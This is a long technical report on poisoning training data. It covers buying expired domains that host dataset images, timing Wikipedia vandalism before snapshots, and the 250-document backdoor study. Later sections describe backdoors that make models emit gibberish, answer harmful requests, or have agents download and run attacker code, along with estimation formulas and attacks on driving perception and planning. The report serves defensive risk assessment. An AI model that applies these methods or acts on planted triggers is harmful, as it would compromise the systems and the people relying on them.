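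In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.01% to 0.61% according to the paper's table, though its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets were generally more exposed. Expired domains held 6.48% of the pictures in a collection of faces from 2010, compared with 0.29% in the English part of a LAION dataset from 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links and some of the earliest had lapsed.

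The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domain. To check whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned error messages instead of pictures, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. About 77% of the traffic appeared to come from a single free program, img2dataset, so a list of people who can change the training data should include that program's maintainers. The largest datasets had fewer complete downloads, because many people use smaller collections drawn from them. A developer who has never downloaded LAION's English dataset may still have trained on part of it under another name.

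A simulated attack on a private copy of LAION-400M suggests that an attacker can reach enough of the dataset to matter. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker needs pictures with suitable captions, so not all of the 40,000 pictures within a $60 budget would be useful for a given target.

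Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that finding the right addresses, buying the domains and preparing suitable material would probably be more trouble than it was worth. Carlini and colleagues found and bought dozens of domains themselves, which suggests that those steps are manageable. Togelius's doubt about the benefit to the attacker is harder to answer.

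They also looked for signs that someone had already done it. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million pictures, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but it was owned by a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but this is fairly weak evidence that nobody had tampered with it. Within about nine months of the dataset's release, 183 million of its pictures had changed, nearly all presumably for innocent reasons, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

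Their second attack, frontrunning, doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers train on the complete copies it publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but roughly 32% of the corrections in Carlini and colleagues' records took more than an hour. If the copying program reaches an article before the correction, the false text stays in that copy permanently. The program works through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour.

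From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in one copy of the English Wikipedia. They made no edits to test this, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep any real attack well below that figure. The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many were higher than the English estimate, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict.

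The effect on a model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supplies a share $s$ of the text and the attacker reaches a share $p$ of its articles, altered articles make up about $s \times p$ of the training data, assuming they are of average length. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, so altered articles would make up nearly 5% of that text. In the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, Wikipedia's share was 1.5%, so they would make up about 0.1%. The share of false words would be even smaller, since an attacker would probably change only a sentence or two in each article.

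After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish cryptographic hashes of their pictures, and img2dataset added an option to check them. Anyone who uses that option is safe from the expired-domain attack on those datasets. But three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came without hashes, and an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% to 0.02% of each for $1,000. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted the random or delayed copying they recommended. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements, so the prices and percentages are now at least three years old.

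Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, is more exposed to poisoning in some respects because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no volunteers who undo bad edits. A page may also legitimately change beyond recognition between crawls.

### Who would want to

The map shows who could poison the data, though far fewer people would do it. Insiders have the best access, since they can often change examples and labels together and may know which checks the developer runs. They might act because of a grievance, a bribe or a strongly held belief. A competitor could want a rival's model to perform badly. A state might want chatbots to repeat its propaganda, or want to plant a hidden fault in cars that another country relies on, and it could afford to place an employee or buy a supplier. These motives are plausible, but Vassilev and colleagues do not attribute any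 of their three real cases to a competitor or a state.

The motive in at least one of those cases was money. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter so that it would let other malicious mail through. Someone with a commercial motive need not be hostile to the developer. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products has a reason to fill the web with praise for those products. Whether that counts as poisoning or aggressive advertising depends on how deceptive it is.

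Activists are the only group that recruits openly. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers to corrupted material, mainly computer code with planted errors. Its members say on their website that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that they want to damage it. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. If so, some of them may have far better access to training data than a web page provides, although the published plan relies on the web. Some artists have a narrower aim and use software that subtly alters their pictures to discourage AI companies from copying them.

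In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described poisoning as both a protest and a real security concern. The same month, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* reported that a poisoning forum on Reddit, created in January, had 46,000 followers. It also reported that such groups had once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

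In that episode, the summary probably repeated a page that the system had just fetched, so it does not show that anyone poisoned a model. Making models worse in general would be hard to do without being noticed, and Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter out Poison Fountain's material easily. A forum's followers could do more harm if they all agreed on one false claim about an obscure subject, because there would be little accurate text to outweigh.

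### Easy or difficult

In a January 2024 NIST news release, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, who co-wrote NIST's classification of attacks, called most of them "fairly easy to mount" and said an attacker could poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples. But the 2025 edition, which she also co-wrote, calls poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process.

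In her example, Oprea assumes that the attacker already controls some training samples, and her point is how few it takes. Her first sentence also covers evasion and the other attacks in the classification, many of which need no access to training data. The 2025 sentence is about an attacker outside the developer's pipeline, who still has to find a way in. An outsider can easily write a few dozen web pages but would struggle to place a few dozen clips in a car company's private archive.

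Even so, the 2025 wording is probably too strong. Tay's users controlled only their own messages, and the buyer of an expired domain controls only some pictures. That wording comes from the half of the report on predictive systems. In the half on generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning may be practical because a small part of the data can be enough. Lecture slides from Northeastern University, based on the work of Carlini and colleagues, draw much the same distinction. They explain that an attack is possible in practice because recent models train on large datasets that nobody has curated.

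An attacker who gets an example into the raw data also needs it to survive filtering and selection, and the model has to learn the intended behaviour from it. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same research, Carlini (2023) remarked that there had been some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no real attacks. That could mean that the attacks are hard, that few people have a reason to try, or that some have gone unnoticed. The last explanation is most plausible for backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

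Developers therefore need to assess each entry on their map separately. A chatbot trained on a public crawl is close to Oprea's assumption, because anyone with a website can supply a few dozen examples. A perception module trained only on the developer's own recordings is closer to the assumption in the 2025 edition, unless the attacker is one of the annotators.

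## Estimating how much corrupted data changes behaviour

People usually quote the poisoning rate, which is the share of a dataset that an attacker controls, but this figure can understate what an attack can do. Adding a few hundred examples to a dataset of many millions usually does very little to make a model worse at everything. But those examples can control what the model does in one narrow situation if the dataset contains few clean examples of that situation.

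### Counting the examples of one context

Consider an idealised model that learns each context separately, where a context might be a phrase in a customer's message or a kind of sign in a photograph. Suppose the training data contain $n$ clean examples of a context, all with the right response, and $m$ poisoned examples, all with the same bad response. If the model gives the bad response a probability $p$, these examples contribute

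$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[\,n\log(1-p) + m\log p\,\big]$$

to the average loss, where $N$ is the number of examples in the whole dataset. The contribution is smallest when

$$p = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

$N$ scales the whole expression but does not move its minimum, so clean examples of other contexts do not affect $p$. In a dataset of a billion examples with $m = 250$, the bad response gets a probability of about 0.25% if the context has 100,000 clean examples, and about 96% if it has 10.

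A chatbot that samples its replies from these probabilities gets gradually worse as $m$ grows. A classifier normally outputs the most probable label, so its answer in that context changes abruptly when $m$ exceeds $n$.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a regression model with a similar property, in which each parameter's estimate depends only on the clean and poisoned examples relevant to it. Real neural networks use the same parameters in many contexts and depart from the formula in several ways.

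If a trigger appears in no clean example, $n$ is zero and the formula gives a probability of 100% after a single poisoned example. But a real network has already learned from other data how to respond to similar inputs, and one example changes its parameters only slightly, so an attacker tends to need some minimum number of examples. Because the network uses many of the same parameters for similar inputs, poisoned examples can also teach it the bad response to inputs that resemble the trigger, and clean examples of those inputs can teach it the right response to the trigger. $n$ therefore has to account for similar examples as well as exact matches.

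Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with Qwen3-8B, a small openly available language model. They told it to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up traits of another copy of itself from apparently unrelated output. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy trained on both sets answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this result, and using twenty times as many of them gave a rate of at most 4%.

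The explanation Clarke and colleagues propose is that "Michael" and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to tie German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model. In the notation used here, with $k$ clean examples that lack the trigger, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

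$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{m} + \dfrac{c}{a + qk}}$$

Here $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, while $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and $m = 5{,}000$ and $q = 1$, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 clean examples. They call this a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain, for example, why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

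They also found the effect in a small image classifier. They took 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all 7. The classifier trained on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then classified 9.8% of patched test pictures of those last four digits as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier labelled patched pictures of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without the extra data, so the clean pictures changed how far the backdoor spread to digits the attacker had not patched.

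None of the added examples combined the trigger with the right response. The formula's $n$ counts examples that do, and these should still weaken a backdoor. Clean examples that look similar but lack the trigger may have no effect, or may help the model distinguish the trigger. In the German experiment, unrelated data, consisting of ordinary instructions and answers, did not bring out the backdoor, and replacing half of the clean lists with this data weakened the backdoor without removing it.

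### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoned pre-training usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

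The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To separate the effect of the amount of clean data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, producing 72 models.

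They measured success by perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger for 300 test passages. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly deteriorated. The table gives the results for 250 poisoned documents and the usual amount of text. The perplexity figures are approximate, read from charts published by Anthropic, and the shares for the two middle sizes are based on the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

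| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens poisoned | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked on the smallest model but had the weakest effect there. With 500 documents, the effect was similar across all four model sizes. If extra clean text diluted the attack, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been affected least. The frequency formula fits this lack of dilution well, because the trigger presumably appeared in almost none of the clean text, so $n$ stayed near zero however much text the researchers added.

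The formula $m/(n+m)$ does not explain why the attack failed on every model given 100 poisoned documents, since its value would still have been close to 1. In the successful runs, triggered output stayed normal until the model had seen somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, then turned to gibberish fairly abruptly, which looks more like a threshold effect than a proportional one.

Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They did this by further training an existing model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, and so into a single update of the parameters. The researchers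 suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. In one test where every batch was entirely poisoned, the backdoor became strong after four batches, or about 4,000 examples at Pythia's batch size. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one backdoor and one way of spreading the documents.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training set combined harmless instructions with harmful requests, half of which had no trigger and were refused, while the other half had the trigger and were answered. Although the total amount of data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

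OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public service, behaved similarly, though it needed more examples than Llama to learn to answer harmful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German with a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest.

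The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. In the sets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest rate tested to 90 at the lowest. Order also mattered, and for Llama, poisoned data placed entirely at the start of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective. An estimate based on the number of examples but not the training settings could be wrong by a factor of four or five.

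The finding that the required number of poisoned examples is "near-constant" applies to the range tested. In formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to different formulas. All these experiments added clean data that lacked the trigger. They show that such data offers little protection, but they did not test what would happen if thousands of clean documents contained the trigger followed by normal text.

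### How far the number carries over

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it before any fine-tuning. It is also largely harmless and easy to learn. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than some of the models in commercial chatbots. The 72 models also did not go through all the later training that a chatbot receives, which might have weakened the backdoor.

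Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these gaps. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. This turned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent read. The other was the word "anthropic" in a file's location, which could turn up in a user's own request.

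With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with the file-path trigger, but on only 10.5% of those with the rare string. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poisoned text with the rare string. The success rate was 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study. It fell to 0.8% when 0.01% of the text was poisoned, which is twenty times as much as in those 2,500 documents. They attribute this drop to noise, since they ran each of the smaller amounts only once.

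These results show that the 250-document figure does not apply to every backdoor. They do not refute the 2025 study, because the behaviour, the later training and the measure of success were all different. The wording of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. Another style of text, with the same 0.1% share and file-path trigger, succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest agent, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three had trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the difference came from model size. This supports Souly and colleagues' warning that bigger models may be no safer, though even the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, is still small.

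The number of poisoned examples needed may not be fixed for human ratings either. Clarke and colleagues cite experiments by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor, meaning one that makes the model comply with harmful requests in general.

The 250 documents in the study were already in the final training set, whereas a page on the web may never get there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training text. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, an attacker who wants $m$ documents in the final set has to alter about $m/r$ pages. For 250 documents, that is roughly 190,000 pages, and the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. They consider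 this feasible with automated commenting, but it would be a much larger and more visible operation than publishing 250 pages. The estimate applies to comments on other people's pages, and someone who controls a site that crawlers regularly collect might have better odds.

### When the share matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to counteract the clean examples in every context. If the clean data doubles throughout, the attacker needs twice as many poisoned examples for the same effect. Corrupting 5% of the labels takes 400 false labels in a set of 8,000 images and 50 million in a set of a billion. The spam attack of 2008 needed only a small share of poisoned messages because each one was the size of a dictionary and affected many contexts at once.

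Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared this kind of damage with a backdoor. They used two sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. From each set, they took 8,000 pictures for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained three older types of classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) give each pixel's brightness a weight, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, here 100. In the first attack, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost.

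| Pictures and classifier | Accuracy with clean data | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
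| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Most of these losses are much smaller than the share of false labels. The frequency formula suggests that this is because random errors are spread over nine wrong labels. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, each context still has about 80% correct labels, while each wrong label gets only about 2%. A classifier that learned every context separately and chose the most common label would lose no accuracy until about 90% of the labels were false. The two linear classifiers presumably lost more because they cannot separate contexts as well. An attacker who gave all the relabelled pictures of a class the same wrong label would need to relabel only half of that class to make the wrong label as common as the correct one.

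In the second attack, Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in a corner of the same shares of pictures and labelled them all as one class. Every classifier then assigned between 96.7% and 100% of the test pictures with the square to that class, at every share. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.15 percentage points for digits and 3.3 for clothing. The random forest learned the backdoor almost perfectly, although the random labels had barely affected it. Developers can therefore infer little about a model's resistance to one kind of poisoning from its resistance to the other.

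The backdoor was already close to its maximum effect when 5% of the training pictures, or 400, were corrupted, so these tests do not show how few corrupted pictures would have been enough. The training sets were all the same size, so the tests also cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of corrupted pictures or on their share of the set. None of the three classifiers is a deep neural network of the kind cars use.

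For language models, Halder and colleagues measured general damage by how much the perplexity on clean text rose when part of the training text was corrupt. For a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the relative increase approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ varied with the size of the model and the length of training. They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the corruption changed the training loss smoothly around a well-defined best solution, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. Their models gave values of $a$ that were not whole numbers. A developer who wants to use such a curve therefore has to fit it to their own type of model, and should not assume that small shares do as little harm as the square law implies.

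### Making a rough estimate

A developer can estimate the effect of a planted behaviour by comparing the number of examples an attacker could add with the number of clean examples of similar inputs. Suppose a developer has two million street images, of which 40,000 show a stop sign and 12 show a stop sign with a yellow sticker. A supplier could add 200 images of stickered stop signs labelled as speed limit signs. These would be only about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would far outnumber the 12 clean images of stickered stop signs.

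1. **Describe the behaviour and its cue.** Here, a stop sign with a yellow sticker gets the label "speed limit". If the worry is that the model will become worse in general, the share of the whole dataset is the right figure, and the remaining steps do not apply.
2. **Count the nearby clean examples twice, narrowly and broadly.** The narrow count includes only examples with the cue and the right response, which gives 12. The broad count includes every stop sign, which gives 40,000. If the developer trains on some images more often than others, the counts should reflect that.
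3. **Estimate how many poisoned examples would reach training.** This is the number a person could submit, multiplied by the fraction likely to survive selection and filtering. If all of the supplier's images get through, $m$ is 200.
4. **Work out $m/(n+m)$ for both counts.** The broad count gives 0.5% and the narrow one 94%, while the share of the whole dataset is only 0.01%. The result depends on whether the model treats stickered signs as a separate context, and an attacker would choose a sticker distinctive enough to make it do so. The narrow figure is therefore the safer one to plan with.
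5. **Compare $m$ with the numbers that worked in experiments.** Fifty to 90 examples were enough for a simple backdoor in fine-tuning, and 250 documents in pre-training, but a harder behaviour needed far more. A number below these is no guarantee of safety, since a higher learning rate or a larger model could lower the requirement. Poisoning rates from driving experiments need the same conversion into numbers of similar clips.

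If the narrow figure is high and the behaviour would be dangerous, the developer can plant a harmless marker in a copy of the data and train a small model on it. The test should use the full mixture of data, because a subset can hide the effect. In the German experiment, a developer who had trained on only the 5,000 suspect lists would have seen no German answers and might have judged the lists safe.

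## Judging the risk to driving systems

Researchers have tested planted triggers on most of the learned parts of a driving system. They poison a copy of the training data, train a model on it and measure how often the trigger works. The success rates are usually high, but most measure a model's output on recorded images. To judge the risk to a real car, a developer also has to ask whether the model's error would change how the car drives, and whether an attacker could have got the poisoned examples into the training data.

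### Signs, lanes and road scenes

The BadNets experiment of 2017 is still the standard example. Gu and colleagues added a small image, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, to photographs of American stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The detector they trained on these pictures misread more than 90% of the stop signs that carried the trigger, but did about as well on ordinary signs as a detector trained on clean data. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, the detector classified it as a speed limit sign. Part of the fault remained after they retrained the network on Swedish signs.

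A lane detector outputs the positions of the lines that the car steers between, rather than a label as a sign detector does. In 2022, Han and colleagues planted a backdoor in lane detectors with traffic cones as the trigger, and their tests included real vehicles. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests that attack on recorded images alongside a new one, DBALD, which uses an image generator to add a natural-looking patch of mud or a cone to the road in an image.

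Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in two public datasets, CULane (88,000 training images of busy urban scenes) and TuSimple (3,600 of highways). The trigger took up about 900 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture. The false labels moved every lane line sideways by 60 pixels, rotated it by 9 degrees, or removed it. With mud as the trigger, average success across four detectors ranged from 67% to 76% on CULane and from 81% to 95% on TuSimple. The CULane results were 3 to 13 percentage points better than those of the 2022 attack.

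When the aim was to move the lines, the success rate was the share of points on the lines that ended up within 20 pixels of the false position. None of these percentages is a share of images, so a rate of 74% could mean that about three-quarters of the points moved in every image, or that all of them moved in about three-quarters of the images. A car might steer quite differently in those two cases.

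The position of the mud made only a moderate difference. Liao and colleagues normally put it where the detector was most sensitive, and placing it at random lowered the attack's average success rate by about 3 points for one detector and 7 for another. Using real objects lowered it more. When they photographed cones on closed roads by day and night, the success rate over 100 pictures was 57%, compared with 74% for the same type of detector when mud was painted into the images. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs reduced the rate to between 45% and 49%. They do not report a test in which a car drove using the detector's output.

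Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, car or person. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attacked segmentation models using a faint circle or triangle as a trigger, typically an eighth as wide as the target object. They changed both the images and the pixel labels in BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images labelled for segmentation. Depending on the version of the attack, the trigger made the model label cars as road, cars as people, pavement as road, or empty road as cars. With 20% of the training images poisoned, between 93% and 98% of the targeted pixels got the wrong class. With 5% poisoned, between 88% and 93% did.

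Success varied much more with the type of object. The trigger made the model label 94% of car pixels as road, but only 75% of pedestrian pixels, 41% of rider pixels and 1% of train pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure for trains to their rarity in the data. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share, since 20% of the images will contain very few trains. A result for cars is therefore a poor guide to the result for pedestrians. Even if the model mislabels three-quarters of a pedestrian's pixels, the remaining quarter may be enough for the car to slow down.

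The damage to ordinary performance depended on the model. Researchers score segmentation by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The newest of the three main models scored 0.632 when clean and at least 0.626 when poisoned. An older model, PSPNet, dropped from 0.589 to about 0.50 in three of the four attacks. Zhang and colleagues say the models largely remained useful, but a developer with a clean PSPNet for comparison would probably notice the drop.

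Researchers also trained a backdoor that erased a car only if it was red and carried the trigger. It worked on 90% to 92% of the targeted pixels. A tester who put the same trigger on a blue car would have seen nothing wrong.

### Planning and control

Poisoning can also affect how a car responds to the objects it has detected. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) studied imitation learning in a simple racing game, using demonstrations by another program. The model receives a picture 96 pixels wide and chooses one of five actions, such as accelerating or turning left. The researchers added a red square, three pixels by three, to the corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. They changed none of the actions, so this was a clean-label attack. The poisoned model accelerated in 96%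 of frames with the square, compared with 31% for a model trained on clean data.

This result makes the hypothetical attack using a marker beside pedestrian crossings somewhat more plausible. In the game, the model could presumably have predicted the demonstrator's acceleration from the road ahead, but it learned to respond to the red square anyway. However, the square looked the same and stayed in the same place in every poisoned frame, whereas a roadside object's appearance and position would change as the car moved.

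The movements of other vehicles can also act as a trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the movements of two other cars, for example when both pass the victim's car at the same time. The attack targeted offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded driving and rewards without trying out actions itself. The poisoned recordings, 10% of the data, showed the trigger followed by a sudden left turn, with the reward altered to match. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the trained model failed to complete 56% to 100% of its journeys when the other cars performed the manoeuvre. Without the manoeuvre, it failed on 0% to 34%, compared with 0% to 23% for a clean model.

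Models trained only on the poisoned recordings and ordinary driving were triggered too easily. They also turned left when a single car passed, and failed on 78% to 100% of journeys with events that only resembled the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore added recordings in which other cars did something similar to the trigger and the victim's car drove correctly, which cut the failure rate to around 10% on the medium and hard maps. These extra recordings served the same purpose as the clean lists of numbers in the German-language experiment.

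The backdoor's effect depended heavily on the training method. On the hardest maps, a model trained by plain imitation failed on 31% of journeys with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect. Models trained by two other methods failed on 78% and 100% of journeys on the same maps. MetaDrive makes the task easier than real driving by giving the model speeds, headings and information about nearby objects as numbers, so the model does not have to recognise the manoeuvre from raw camera or lidar data.

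Some newer systems contain a world model, which predicts the next few frames of video. A separate planner then uses the world model's internal description of that future to choose a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned VaViM, an open-source world model, while fine-tuning it on clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each clip had four frames as input and four for the model to predict. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that such riders would disappear.

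Shuai and colleagues trained the planner only on correct driving, but it still inherited the error. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the world model erased the rider and the planner kept going in 86.2% of test clips, compared with 12.5% when VaViM had been fine-tuned on clean clips. With 2.5% poisoned, the figure was 70%. A rider in blue set off the same failure in 24.6% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so the backdoor also responded to things that resembled the trigger. Ordinary tests with cyclists might therefore reveal part of the problem. But the attacker would not have to stage anything on the road, because delivery riders would supply the trigger.

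Published evidence on driving systems built on vision-language models is harder to compare with the rest. Chen and colleagues describe attacks in which an object such as a balloon, seen by the camera, makes the model give the driving system a dangerous instruction. These models can recognise a balloon at many sizes and angles, which should make it a more robust trigger than a fixed patch of pixels. Developers also tend to fine-tune these models on fairly small datasets, but the numbers from the text-only fine-tuning experiments may not apply to driving images. A false answer would matter more in a car that follows the model's instructions directly than in a design like Waymo's, where the model's output is one of several inputs to the planner.

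The table compares the main results of the five newer experiments.

| Part attacked | Data and share poisoned | Trigger | Success with the trigger | Performance without it | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection (Liao and colleagues) | CULane, 10% | Mud | 67–76% of lane points or lanes | Accuracy 0.8 to 3.1 points lower | Images |
| Segmentation (Zhang and colleagues) | BDD100K, 20% | Faint circle or triangle | 93–98% of targeted pixels | Overlap score at least 0.626, against 0.632 (newest model) | Images |
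| Imitation (Kalra and colleagues) | Racing game, 2.31% | Red square | 96% of frames | Average score 839, against 841 | Game |
| Reinforcement learning (Chen and colleagues) | Simulated driving, 10% | Movements of two cars | 56–100% of journeys failed | 0–34% failed, against 0–23% | Simulator |
| Video prediction (Shuai and colleagues) | nuScenes, 5% | Rider in yellow | 86% of clips | Path error 33.8, against 37.2 | Recorded clips |

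The success rates are in different units, so they can't be compared to find which part of a car is easiest to attack. A wrong action changed the model's next input only in the game and the simulator. The other three experiments used recordings, which stayed the same whatever the model did.

### Smoothing over time

A car's software rarely acts on a single frame. The camera may take ten or more pictures a second, and a tracking program typically keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it several times in a row. This works well against random errors. If each frame fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of $k$ failures in a row is

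$$P = p^k$$

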